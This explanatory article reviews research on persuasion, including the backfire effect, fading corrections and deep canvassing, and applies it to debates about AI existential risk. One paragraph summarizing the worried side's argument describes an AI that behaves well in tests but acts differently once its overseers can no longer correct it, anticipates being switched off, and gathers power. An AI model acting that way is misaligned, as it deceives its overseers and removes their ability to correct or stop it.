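# What research on changing minds says about conversations on AI risk

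## What counts as changing someone's mind, and how is it measured?

Persuasion research, done mostly in psychology and political science, studies how people revise their views and how others can influence them to do so. Much of it concerns politics and health, but some researchers have recently applied its methods to the newer disagreement over existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. People who worry about this risk often want to convince friends, colleagues and officials who don't, and many skeptics want to change the minds of those who worry. Both groups need to know what counts as a changed mind, because a conversation can change a person in one respect and leave them the same in others.

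### Belief, attitude, intention, behavior

A belief is what a person takes to be true, and researchers often measure it as confidence from 0 to 100. An attitude is how favorably the person views a group, a policy or a thing. An intention is a plan to act, and behavior is the act itself. Someone could believe that AI might end humanity, feel warmly toward the companies building it, and intend to write to a senator but never do it.

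People can change a factual belief without changing the attitudes related to it. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign. In the first, people read a news article in which Donald Trump described rising crime, and some read a version that added federal statistics on the long fall in crime. On a five-point scale of how much crime had risen, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 without the correction and 3.31 with it, but their ratings of Trump did not change significantly. In the second, on the night of the first presidential debate, a fact-check about jobs in Michigan and Ohio corrected beliefs about unemployment, but five days later it had made no difference to how people planned to vote. This needn't be irrational, since few people choose a president based on one statistic.

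Intentions are also an unreliable guide to behavior. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that intentions account for 18 to 23 percent of the variation in behavior. Experiments suggest a weaker link than these correlations do, with a medium-to-large change in intentions producing a small-to-medium change in behavior. A Hong Kong study of flu vaccination, *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, cites an estimate that about 47 percent of people who intend to act fail to do so.

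Attitudes and behavior can respond to different kinds of talk. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models chat with British adults for about seven minutes and try to persuade them to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that most improved people's opinion of the petition were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero, though with only 15 versions in the first and 8 in the second, a modest link could have gone undetected. In the second experiment, the version instructed to supply information about the issue was among the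 best at changing attitudes but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes moved mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

*Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors* (Albarracin, 2025) also separates knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and habits, counting them among sixteen things that behavior-change programs can try to shift, with varying success. Anyone who hopes a colleague will "take AI risk seriously" should therefore decide whether that means assigning the risk a higher probability or changing jobs, since a conversation that leads to one may do little to bring about the other.

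### How an experiment isolates the effect

The obvious way to measure a change of mind is to ask people what they think before and after a conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of this kind from a book talk at Harvard. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, presented its case, and Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments. The audience's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but only because people chose among seven ranges and the middle answer moved from one range to the next.

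Nobody can tell how much of that rise the arguments caused. Being asked the same question twice can change people's answers, and so can spending an evening among people who chose to attend a talk on extinction. Random assignment deals with this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to have the conversation or to join a control group, which gets nothing or something unrelated. The two groups should then be similar in age, politics, temperament and traits nobody measured, and the same news reaches both. Nyhan and colleagues gave their control group an article about birdwatching. Hackenburg and colleagues had theirs chat with an AI about a neutral topic, which is a stricter comparison because it rules out the possibility that simply talking to a chatbot caused the change.

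In a hypothetical experiment, two groups each start with an average confidence of 70 out of 100 in some belief. One group has a conversation that challenges the belief, and the other talks about something else.

| | Before | Right after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 70 | 60 | 64 |
| Control group | 70 | 68 | 68 |
| Net effect | | 8 points | 4 points |

The treated group's average rating fell by 10 points, but the control group's fell by 2 without any challenge to the belief, so the conversation accounts for 8 points of the drop. Whether 8 points is a lot depends on how widely people differ to begin with, so researchers divide by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of answers around the average. If the standard deviation is 20 points here, the effect size is d = (10 − 2) / 20 = 0.4. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If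 the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 means that the average treated person now holds the belief less firmly than about 66% of the control group.

A d of 0.4 describes an average change, so the same 8 points could mean that everyone dropped a little or that one person in five dropped by 40 points while the rest didn't move. The value of d also depends on who took part. Among people who mostly agree with one another, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 8 points would give a d of 0.8.

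Chance can also affect the gap between two group averages. The uncertainty in that gap, called its standard error, is the standard deviation times √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group. If the standard deviation is 20 points and the measured gap is 8, groups of 50 give a standard error of 4 points and a plausible range for the true effect of about 0 to 16. Groups of 800 give a standard error of 1 point and a range of about 6 to 10. Adjusting for people's starting answers can narrow the range further.

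A follow-up survey shows whether the change lasts. In the example, the net effect a month later is 4 points, half the original effect. The control group has to answer the follow-up too, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell a fading effect from a general drift in opinion.

Controls matter even more when the study is about firm beliefs. Researchers recruit people who score high on the belief, and some of those people scored high partly by accident, because they were in a bad mood or misread the question. When they are asked again, their answers tend to move back toward the average even without any persuasion, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the wider population averages 50 and people's first and second answers correlate at 0.9, a group picked for averaging 70 should average 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68 the second time. The control group in the table fell by the same 2 points,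 which would have looked like persuasion in a study without controls.

Dropout can also make a conversation look more successful than it was. If 100 treated people average 60 on confidence, and 20 of them who hated the conversation and still rate their confidence at 80 ignore the follow-up survey, the 80 who reply will average 55. The effect seems to have grown by 5 points, though no one has changed their mind. Real studies lose people at about this rate or a higher one. Nyhan and colleagues had 825 people in their debate-night analysis and 527 five days later. They checked whether the fact-check had affected who came back and found no significant difference, which is reassuring but can't rule out the problem. At Harvard, about 180 people attended, 129 answered the first survey and 113 answered the second, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people across both.

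The demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants, is probably the hardest problem to eliminate. The Harvard audience had just spent an hour on the case that AI could kill everyone when they were asked again how likely that was. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and kept the polling anonymous to reduce it. Random assignment doesn't remove the effect, because only the treated group is given a hint about what the researcher wants. Some researchers disguise the follow-up as an unrelated survey. Others measure something that requires more of participants than choosing a number on a scale. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, counted only people who went to a separate website and signed with their name and email address. Some participants might still do that to please the researcher, but fewer than would change a rating.

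### The disagreement about AI

People who think the risk is serious argue roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform humans at nearly everything, including AI research. Engineers train these systems rather than writing their goals line by line, and they have no reliable way to check which goals the training produced. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers money, computing power and influence, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. A system able to out-plan its overseers could behave well in every test, then stop behaving well once they could no longer correct it. An off switch would be little help if the system had foreseen its use. Companies and countries that stop to check fall behind their competitors, and a failure on this scale might not leave anyone a second try. The risk doesn't have to be certain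 to matter, just as people would refuse to board a plane with a few percent chance of crashing.

People who doubt the risk from AI see it as software that people build, sell and can turn off. Animals fear death because they evolved to, they argue, and a program trained to complete tasks has no such history. Language models learn from human writing, so they may be better at interpreting what people want than the machines in older thought experiments. Even a clever system still needs factories, permissions and human cooperation, and getting them takes time in which people can notice failures and fix them. Estimates of the danger aren't based on past cases, so a precise figure can lend authority to a hunch. Caution also makes patients wait longer for treatments, and talk of extinction draws attention from harms that AI already causes.

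People tend to hold several of these positions together. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own were also more likely to think that people can always switch them off. P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability of catastrophe, and among prominent researchers it ranges from effectively zero to 99%.

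Polls suggest that most Americans are uneasy about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. About a week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

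Answers depend on the question's wording, though, and "concerned that it could" is a low bar. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on an early-summer poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In it, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, so most of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. Opinion may also be starting to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, compared with 45% in 2023.

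The sentence "AI is a serious risk" combines four claims that call for different kinds of argument. One is factual and covers what present systems can do, whether any have deceived their testers, and how well engineers understand them. A person who is wrong about these things can look at the evidence today. Another is a forecast, for which the evidence hasn't arrived yet. Two people can accept every current fact and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 50%. They may get further by looking for a crux, a claim that would change either person's conclusion if that person changed their mind about it.

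Some disagreement about AI risk comes from values. Two people who agree on a 2% chance of extinction can disagree about whether it justifies delaying a cancer drug, and no statistic will settle that. The voters in Jain's poll who expect extinction but rank it below their other concerns don't obviously lack information, since more evidence that AI is dangerous would only confirm what they already believe.

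The last part is trust, since hardly anyone can check the technical arguments personally. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who are among the best-known people warning about the technology. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, tried an argument that relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Yet respondents backed all six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so they could agree on what to do without agreeing on the danger.

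## Do people hold a belief harder when they are corrected?

Corrections usually move people some way toward the facts, although the change is often modest and may be gone within months. If correcting a friend about AI instead made the friend more certain of the opposite view, researchers would call that a backfire effect. For several years journalists and teachers repeated that this effect was common, but later experiments have mostly failed to find it.

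### The Iraq experiment and its replications

The idea became well known largely through *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In fall 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story in which President George W. Bush warned in a campaign speech that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, the official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active program to make them when the US invaded. All the students then rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with a statement that Iraq had possessed such weapons and that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

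Among conservatives, 32% of those who didn't read the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who did. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who read an unwelcome fact argue against it in their heads, and that some argue so hard that they end up with more reasons for their old view than before.

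Only 33 of the students were conservatives. If similar numbers of them read each version, the gap of 32 points has a standard error of about 17, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 65 points. The main statistical test, which used the full scale and all 130 students, did find a significant backfire among conservatives. The statement was also an odd test of whether people had absorbed the correction, because a student who was already sure the weapons existed could read that nobody had found any and reasonably conclude that Saddam must have hidden them.

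Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq test the next spring in a round of tests with 197 students, using a simpler story and question. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. They weren't sure why. The Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, conservatives may have cared less about the issue by then, and the new wording may have mattered. Nyhan and Reifler had also labeled some articles as coming from the New York Times and others as coming from Fox News, and were surprised that the label did not detectably change how the corrections worked.

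Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, also political scientists, then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. They showed people misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction, and asked what they believed. The journalism institute Poynter (2016) described an early version with 8,100 people and 36 topics. Corrections backfired on only one topic, Iraq's weapons, and the backfire disappeared when that correction was phrased more simply. The final version covered 52 topics and more than 10,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved the beliefs of liberals on 85% of issues, of moderates on 96% and of conservatives on 83%.

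Other researchers have had similar results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reviewed seven major studies in *Does the “backfire effect” exist*. The two older ones, from 2010 and 2012, found some backfire, mainly on very contentious topics or where the claim was ambiguous. The five published from 2015 to 2019 found none. Nyhan has since changed his mind. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), he calls the effect extremely rare and notes that he and Reifler found it in only two of their five original experiments.

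### How noisy answers can look like backfire

If backfire is so rare, why did several teams report it? Part of the answer is that people don't carry an exact number around for each of their beliefs. Someone who rates a false claim at 4 out of 10 today might say 6 in three weeks without having thought about it in between. Each answer is roughly the person's underlying belief plus a random error, so the change that a researcher sees is

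observed change = real change + second error − first error.

If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. A researcher might count a backfire whenever someone's rating rises by two points or more. The table gives the share of people who would meet that definition by chance alone, assuming errors follow a bell curve and ignoring the ends of the scale.

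| Typical error in each answer (σ) | Nobody's belief changes | A correction lowers everyone's belief by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 1.5 points | 17% | 8% |
| 2.5 points | 29% | 20% |

In the bottom row, one person in five appears to have dug in, though the correction worked on everybody.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested whether corrections make people believe false claims more. They asked people to rate their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10. Some claims were politically charged, such as one about the cause of the gender pay gap, and others were trivial, such as the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. One group read a correction after rating each claim and another group didn't, and both rated the claims again three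 weeks later. In the first experiment, with 388 people, an average of 12.7% of the corrected group raised their rating of a claim by at least two points. In the group that read no corrections, the figure was 24.0%, partly because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Without that second group, the increases in the corrected group could have been mistaken for a backfire effect.

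The researchers also measured how consistently people answered each claim when nobody had corrected them. Corrections seemed to backfire more often on claims with less consistent answers. The correlation between consistency and backfiring was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in a second with 532 people. Corrections were no more likely to backfire on claims that people considered important or believed strongly. That counts against the theory that people hold a belief harder when a correction threatens something they care about, although 21 claims is a small number for this kind of analysis and the researchers hadn't sought out committed conspiracy theorists.

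Random error can't explain everything, because it affects the treated and control groups alike, but it does make results from a group as small as 33 conservatives unreliable. The risk of a false result grows with the number of groups researchers check. If a correction has no effect on anyone and a researcher tests 20 separate subgroups, the chance that at least one will show a statistically significant backfire is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. As far as Swire-Thompson and colleagues know, backfires attributed to a threatened worldview have appeared only in subgroups, and those subgroups differ from study to study.

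Asking several questions about the same belief reduces measurement error, because the mistakes partly cancel. An earlier review, *Searching for the backfire effect* by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), covered 72 measures, half of which relied on a single question. Those single-question measures accounted for 81% of the reported backfires. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an experiment in which a list of vaccine myths and facts had backfired, but used several questions for each outcome, and the backfire didn't reappear.

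People can give inconsistent answers because they haven't formed a view yet and come up with a fresh answer each time, rather than because the question was bad. A friend who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% before an argument and 10% a week later may have hardened against the idea, or may never have had a settled number.

### The dispute over science corrections

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis, which combines many experiments into one estimate, of attempts to correct false claims about science. They concluded that such attempts were, on average, not successful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues challenged that conclusion in October 2025 in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They give the original estimate as d = 0.11, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.26, based on 75 studies. Some other papers cite it as 0.19,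 which is also indistinguishable from zero. They object that the estimate averages two different quantities.

In a hypothetical study, people who never hear a false claim rate it at 3 out of 10, people who hear it rate it at 7, and people who hear it and then read a correction rate it at 5. The standard deviation is 2. The correction effect compares the corrected people with those who heard only the false claim, so it is (7 − 5) / 2 = 1.0, which is large. The persistence effect measures the remaining damage by comparing the corrected people with those who never heard the claim, so it is (5 − 3) / 2 = 1.0. Chan and Albarracín put a minus sign in front of the persistence effects and pooled them with the correction effects. In this example, that gives an average of zero, although the correction undid half the damage.

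If the correction had lowered belief only from 7 to 6, the two numbers would be 0.5 and −1.5, and their average would be −0.5. Chan and Albarracín count a negative score as a backfire, so they would class this result as one even though the correction lowered belief.

*Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) defends pooling correction effects with persistence effects. Chan and Albarracin point out that only 28% of the experiments measured both, so keeping just one kind would have meant discarding many results. They also found signs of selective publication, since small effects of both kinds seemed to be missing from the literature, and the pooled results looked more balanced than either set alone. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because two opposite biases can cancel in an average while both remain in the data.

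The reply also gives the correction effect by itself as d = 0.39 (range 0.28 to 0.50). Chan and Albarracín say they never claimed that corrections do nothing, and that their original paper reported this figure. The two teams also disagree about how other scientists have read that paper. Butler and colleagues estimate that 35% of the papers citing it used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín went through the same 52 papers and counted six that did, or about 12%.

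The dispute is over what counts as a successful correction. On average, corrections of science misinformation leave people believing a false claim less than they would without the correction, but usually still more than if they had never heard the claim. Someone deciding whether to correct a colleague can't undo what the colleague has already heard, so the effect compared with no correction, 0.39, is more useful for that decision, though selective publishing has probably inflated it.

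### Fading, unchanged attitudes and reactance

Corrections disappoint people for more ordinary reasons than backfire, most often because their effects wear off. Nyhan's example is the rumor that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. In April 2011 Obama released his full birth certificate from Hawaii, about as clear a correction as one can imagine, and the share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose at once. By 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level.

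The effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 faded as well. In 2020 and 2021, researchers showed people in the United States and Great Britain four articles debunking false claims, for example that antibiotics cure the disease or that China built the virus as a weapon. Americans then rated the claims about 0.23 points less accurate on a four-point scale, and Britons about 0.25 points less. The drop was often larger among people who had been more misinformed to begin with. In the next survey, about a month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, the researchers found no remaining effect and could rule out one larger than 0.06 points for Americans and 0.09 for Britons. Showing the articles a second time didn't make the effect last longer.

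Corrections fade partly because people forget them, but Nyhan puts much of the blame on politicians and commentators who keep repeating the false claim after people have read one fact-check. Most people never see the fact-check. Among Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check. Some corrections do last for weeks, and the effects of personalized AI dialogues about conspiracy theories have lasted longer.

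Even a lasting correction may not change a person's attitudes, as with the Trump supporters who accepted the crime statistics. Nyhan describes how people can accept a fact and then interpret it to suit their politics, for example by blaming the other party for it or by doubting the source. In one experiment described in Nyhan and Reifler's review of earlier work, researchers gave Illinois residents accurate facts about welfare spending, but the residents' opinions about welfare policy didn't change. In another, researchers asked students how much of the national budget went to welfare and how much should, then told them the real figure. The students' opinions did change, perhaps because they had just committed to a number and could see how far off it was.

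The way a person delivers a correction can also provoke resistance. Psychologists call the resistance people feel when someone seems to be taking away their freedom to decide reactance. A person who feels pushed may reject a claim they would have accepted from a friendlier speaker, because giving in would mean losing the argument. Reactance is easy to confuse with the backfire effect, but it is caused by the pressure, and the same facts might have persuaded them without it.

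*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, a paper on mathematical models of persuasion, summarizes older experiments in which people moved away from the persuader's view. This happened when the message contained insults, and when people had announced their opinion in public but not when they had kept it to themselves. If those results hold up, a skeptic who has just told a dinner table that AI risk is nonsense will be harder to persuade at the table than alone the next day.

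Reactance is also a convenient explanation for any attempt that goes badly, and researchers sometimes suggest it without measuring it. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports on short videos that taught people to recognize manipulative tactics before encountering them. The videos had some small unwanted effects, including lower confidence in spotting manipulation and more willingness to share certain manipulative posts. The paper mentions reactance as one possible reason, along with the simpler one that the videos contained too much theory.

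### When hearing the other side hardened views

One well-known field experiment did find people moving away from views they disagreed with. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) asked Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week for their views on a range of social policies. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group money to follow an automated account for a month that shared messages from politicians, commentators and news organizations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account were more conservative afterwards than those who hadn't.

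The experiment measured how a month of messages from political opponents, most of whom were addressing their own supporters, affected people's opinions on policy. It did not test what happens when someone corrects a false belief. The accounts retweeted what the researchers call elites, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters, and the Los Angeles Times (2018) noted that people might have been more receptive to messages from ordinary people. Science Trends' *Exposure To Opposing Political Opinions Online Can Increase Political Polarization* raises the possibility that Republicans were reacting against elites as such. Bail and colleagues warn against applying the result to face-to-face settings, since other research has found that such contact can reduce prejudice.

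Experiments on Facebook have given different results. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month experiment in which people saw news from outlets on the other side and came to dislike their opponents less. During the 2020 US election, researchers cut the amount of like-minded content that 23,377 Facebook users saw by about a third, so they saw more from the other side. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, this made no measurable difference to eight attitudes and beliefs, including how extreme people's politics were and whether they believed false claims.

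The Twitter experiment is therefore good evidence that a steady supply of partisan messages can harden views, but not that a conversation will. For AI risk, the closest equivalent would be paying skeptics to spend a month reading posts by the most alarmed people online, or paying worried people to spend a month reading mockery from skeptics.

### Answering a denier in public

Some scientists are reluctant to debate people who reject established findings because they fear a backfire. In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, Schmid and Betsch (2019) tested whether staying silent is any safer, using six online experiments with 1,773 people in total. Participants heard or read an interview in the style of a radio show, in which a guest argued against vaccination or, in one experiment, against the science of climate change. Some then got a reply from an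 advocate for science, and others got none.

Schmid and Betsch compared two ways for an advocate to answer a guest who argues against vaccination or other behavior that the science supports. A topic rebuttal deals with the facts, so if the guest says that vaccines aren't completely safe, the advocate describes their excellent safety record. A technique rebuttal deals with the form of the argument. The advocate points out that no medicine is 100% safe, and that the guest is holding vaccines to a standard nothing could meet. When nobody answered, the guest's arguments lowered people's opinion of the behavior and their intention to do it. Scientific American reports that both kinds of rebuttal reduced the guest's influence, especially among people already inclined toward antiscience beliefs. Using both together worked no better than using one, and rebuttals didn't backfire even among groups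 that seemed likely to resist, such as American conservatives.

Technique rebuttal has a practical advantage, because deniers use the same few tactics on many subjects. An advocate who recognizes a demand for impossible certainty can answer it without knowing the literature on every vaccine.

These experiments measured how replies affected the audience, not the guest. A reply that works on listeners might still annoy the person it answers, especially if it effectively accuses them of arguing dishonestly. Such a reply also works best where the science is settled. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe are not denying an established result, and neither are people who expect one, so responding to either group by exposing their supposed tricks could easily be both mistaken and rude.

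## Do stories and respectful listening change minds?

One of the best-tested ways to change someone's mind in a private conversation is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser talks with a voter for about ten minutes or more, exchanging personal stories and listening without judgment. In most experiments it has shifted attitudes a little, often for weeks or months. When researchers tested the stories and the respectful listening separately, after years of crediting both, the stories changed people's views and the listening added no measurable effect.

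### What happens on the doorstep

Kalla and Broockman (2019) describe these conversations in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. A canvasser knocks on a voter's door unannounced, asks for the voter's view on a policy that affects a group such as unauthorized immigrants, and asks what considerations the voter sees on each side.

In the immigration canvass, canvassers then told stories about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked about the voter's own experience with immigrants. They also asked about a time when the voter really needed compassion and someone showed it. They had to be curious about the answers and avoid criticizing them, even hostile ones. Their questions invited the voter to connect the stories to the policy, in the hope that the voter would say aloud something that went against their earlier view. The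 canvassers corrected common misconceptions and explained their own position only after this. They ended by asking whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and why.

Canvassers developed the questions by trying out prompts for about six weeks on voters who weren't in the study. They dropped one that asked about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because it seemed to do less to help voters understand immigrants' lives.

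The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, followed a canvasser during the 2024 race for governor as she talked about abortion with a man who usually voted Republican. He told her he had become a father at 16, and she told him that she had fallen dangerously ill while pregnant at 19 and had chosen an abortion. She remarked that he seemed to care about the choices his daughters would have, and he agreed to consider the Democrat. He had opposed abortion bans from the start, so she had connected his vote to a view he already held. She said that another man had tried to run her over, and on some days nobody on her list opened the door. In about four months of nearly full-time work she knocked on more than 3,000 doors, and she guessed that she had shifted the views of about 20 people.

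Kalla and Broockman expected the method to work for two reasons. People resist persuasion partly because giving in means admitting a mistake, which is less painful with a listener who doesn't judge them. People also find it easier to dispute an argument than a story. If a canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, the voter can reply that they still compete for jobs, but the voter has no obvious reply to a story about what happened to somebody.

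### A fraud and a real experiment

The method comes from the Los Angeles LGBT Center. After 52% of California voters approved a ban on gay marriage in 2008, the Center's Dave Fleischer took canvassers into the neighborhoods where his side had lost most heavily, to ask people why they had voted for the ban. Over thousands of conversations, the canvassers learned that their own ideas about persuasion didn't work, and they settled on exchanging stories. They called people back six to nine months later. According to Fleischer, the voters remembered their own stories and that the canvassers had been nice, but had forgotten the canvassers' stories.

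In 2014 Michael LaCour, a graduate student at UCLA, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia, reported in *Science* that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser had produced a large change in attitudes that lasted at least nine months. Campaigns started copying the method and donors moved money to it. Then two other graduate students, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, tried to repeat the study and couldn't. They set out their concerns about LaCour's work, which turned out to be fraudulent, and Green asked the journal to retract the paper. Whether the method, known as deep canvassing, worked was still an open question, because nobody had really tested it.

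Broockman and Kalla ran a real test in Miami and published it in 2016. They mailed a survey to 68,000 voters and randomly assigned 1,825 of them to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. Canvassers reached 501 of those assigned. Broockman and Kalla surveyed people again three days, three weeks and three months later. Even at three months, those assigned to the conversation about transgender people were less prejudiced than those assigned to the one about recycling. The effect size was d = 0.16 among everyone who came to the door and 0.22 among those who then talked with the canvasser. Broockman and Kalla released their data and had others verify the work.

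The Miami canvassers had told stories, asked for stories, shown a video, listened without judging and explained who transgender people are. Any of these could have been responsible.

### Stories against arguments

Kalla and Broockman's next three experiments tried to narrow this down. In all, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places.

The most informative experiment took place in central Tennessee and in Fresno and Orange County, California, shortly before the 2018 midterm elections. Kalla and Broockman invited 217,600 registered voters to an online survey that didn't mention canvassing, and 7,870 took part. They randomly assigned these people to three groups. The first was due to get the full conversation about immigration. The second was due to get the same conversation without the exchange of stories, which left the talking points and the corrections of misconceptions, much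 like an ordinary political canvass. The third, a control group, was due to get about a minute of talk on an unrelated subject. People who open the door to a stranger may differ from people who don't, so the short chat let the researchers compare only those who opened the door in each group.

Canvassers reached 2,374 people. They answered 13 questions about immigration policy and their feelings toward unauthorized immigrants about one week, one month and four and a half months later. The full conversation had an average effect of d = 0.08 across the three surveys. The version with arguments alone had an average effect of d = 0.02, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero, though a slightly larger effect is possible. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant.

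The effect on policy views was 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 in the last survey, so most of it seems to have lasted through an election campaign in which Donald Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants. The effect on prejudice was smaller, and by the last survey it could have been due to chance. Even so, the change outlasted the effects of the COVID-19 fact-checks, and it also occurred among Republicans.

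A demand effect is an unlikely explanation. The surveys looked unrelated to the visit, and no respondent mentioned suspecting a connection. Voters who heard only arguments could also tell what the canvasser wanted them to think, yet their answers barely changed.

Voters may have responded to the extra attention in the full conversation, which averaged 11 minutes compared with 5 for the shorter one. Kalla and Broockman reply that lengthening the shorter conversation with more arguments would have created a different problem, because nobody could tell whether those arguments were weak. They also found no benefit from a longer conversation in their second experiment.

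That experiment was about transgender people and took place in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale, Arizona. Some canvassers exchanged stories with voters and also showed them a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to force her into the men's restroom. Others showed and discussed the video without exchanging stories. Both versions had an effect of 0.08. In the third experiment, the conversations took place by telephone and lasted under seven minutes on average, and the effect fell to 0.04. The follow-up surveys in both experiments showed people an advertisement for the opposing side, and the effects were about the same afterward.

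If support for a policy follows a bell curve, half of voters already support it, and a conversation shifts everyone by the same amount, then a shift of 0.08 standard deviations raises support from 50% to 53.2%. That is about three extra supporters for every 100 people who answer the door. If only 10% supported the policy initially, the same shift would add one or two per 100. The table assumes 50% initial support and covers only people who got as far as telling the canvasser their view.

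| Conversation | d, everyone who answered | d, those who began talking | Extra supporters per 100 who began talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | 0.16 | 0.22 | 9 |
| Immigration, stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Immigration, arguments only | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 (could be zero) |
| Transgender people, personal stories and video | 0.08 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Transgender people, video story only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 4 |
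| Transgender people, by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 | 3 |

The results from the survey answers were similar. People in the control group strongly supported 29% of the pro-immigrant policies on average, compared with 33% among people who had the full conversation. Support of any strength was 2.2 percentage points higher after the conversation, just short of statistical significance. Some of the change therefore came from people more strongly supporting policies they already supported.

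All these figures are net, so three extra supporters could mean that three people changed their minds, or that eight became supporters and five stopped being supporters. At 11 minutes each, the immigration conversations took nearly six hours per extra supporter, not counting time spent at doors nobody opened. A brief for campaigners, *Deep Canvass, Deep Change* (2019), gives a higher figure, reporting that 8% of voters who have such conversations change their minds on immigration policy.

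Kalla and Broockman warn against overstating the effects, which many psychologists would call small. But most door-to-door campaigning has no measurable lasting effect, so a campaign may have no better option. The results are less encouraging for someone who wants to convince one particular friend.

### Whose story matters

The video result was an early clue that voters didn't need to tell stories themselves. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, followed it up with three field studies and a survey experiment. Earlier canvassers had asked voters to recall a time they faced a situation like the group's and encouraged them to talk about group members' experiences. They had also told voters what someone in the group had been through, which Kalla and Broockman call perspective-getting. When canvassers dropped both requests and only told the story,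 the effects were no weaker and still lasted.

Fleischer's canvassers had concluded nearly the opposite from their follow-up calls. Voters remembered their own stories best, but those stories apparently weren't what changed their attitudes. Kalla told The Assembly that the canvasser's story is the most important one and has to be really good.

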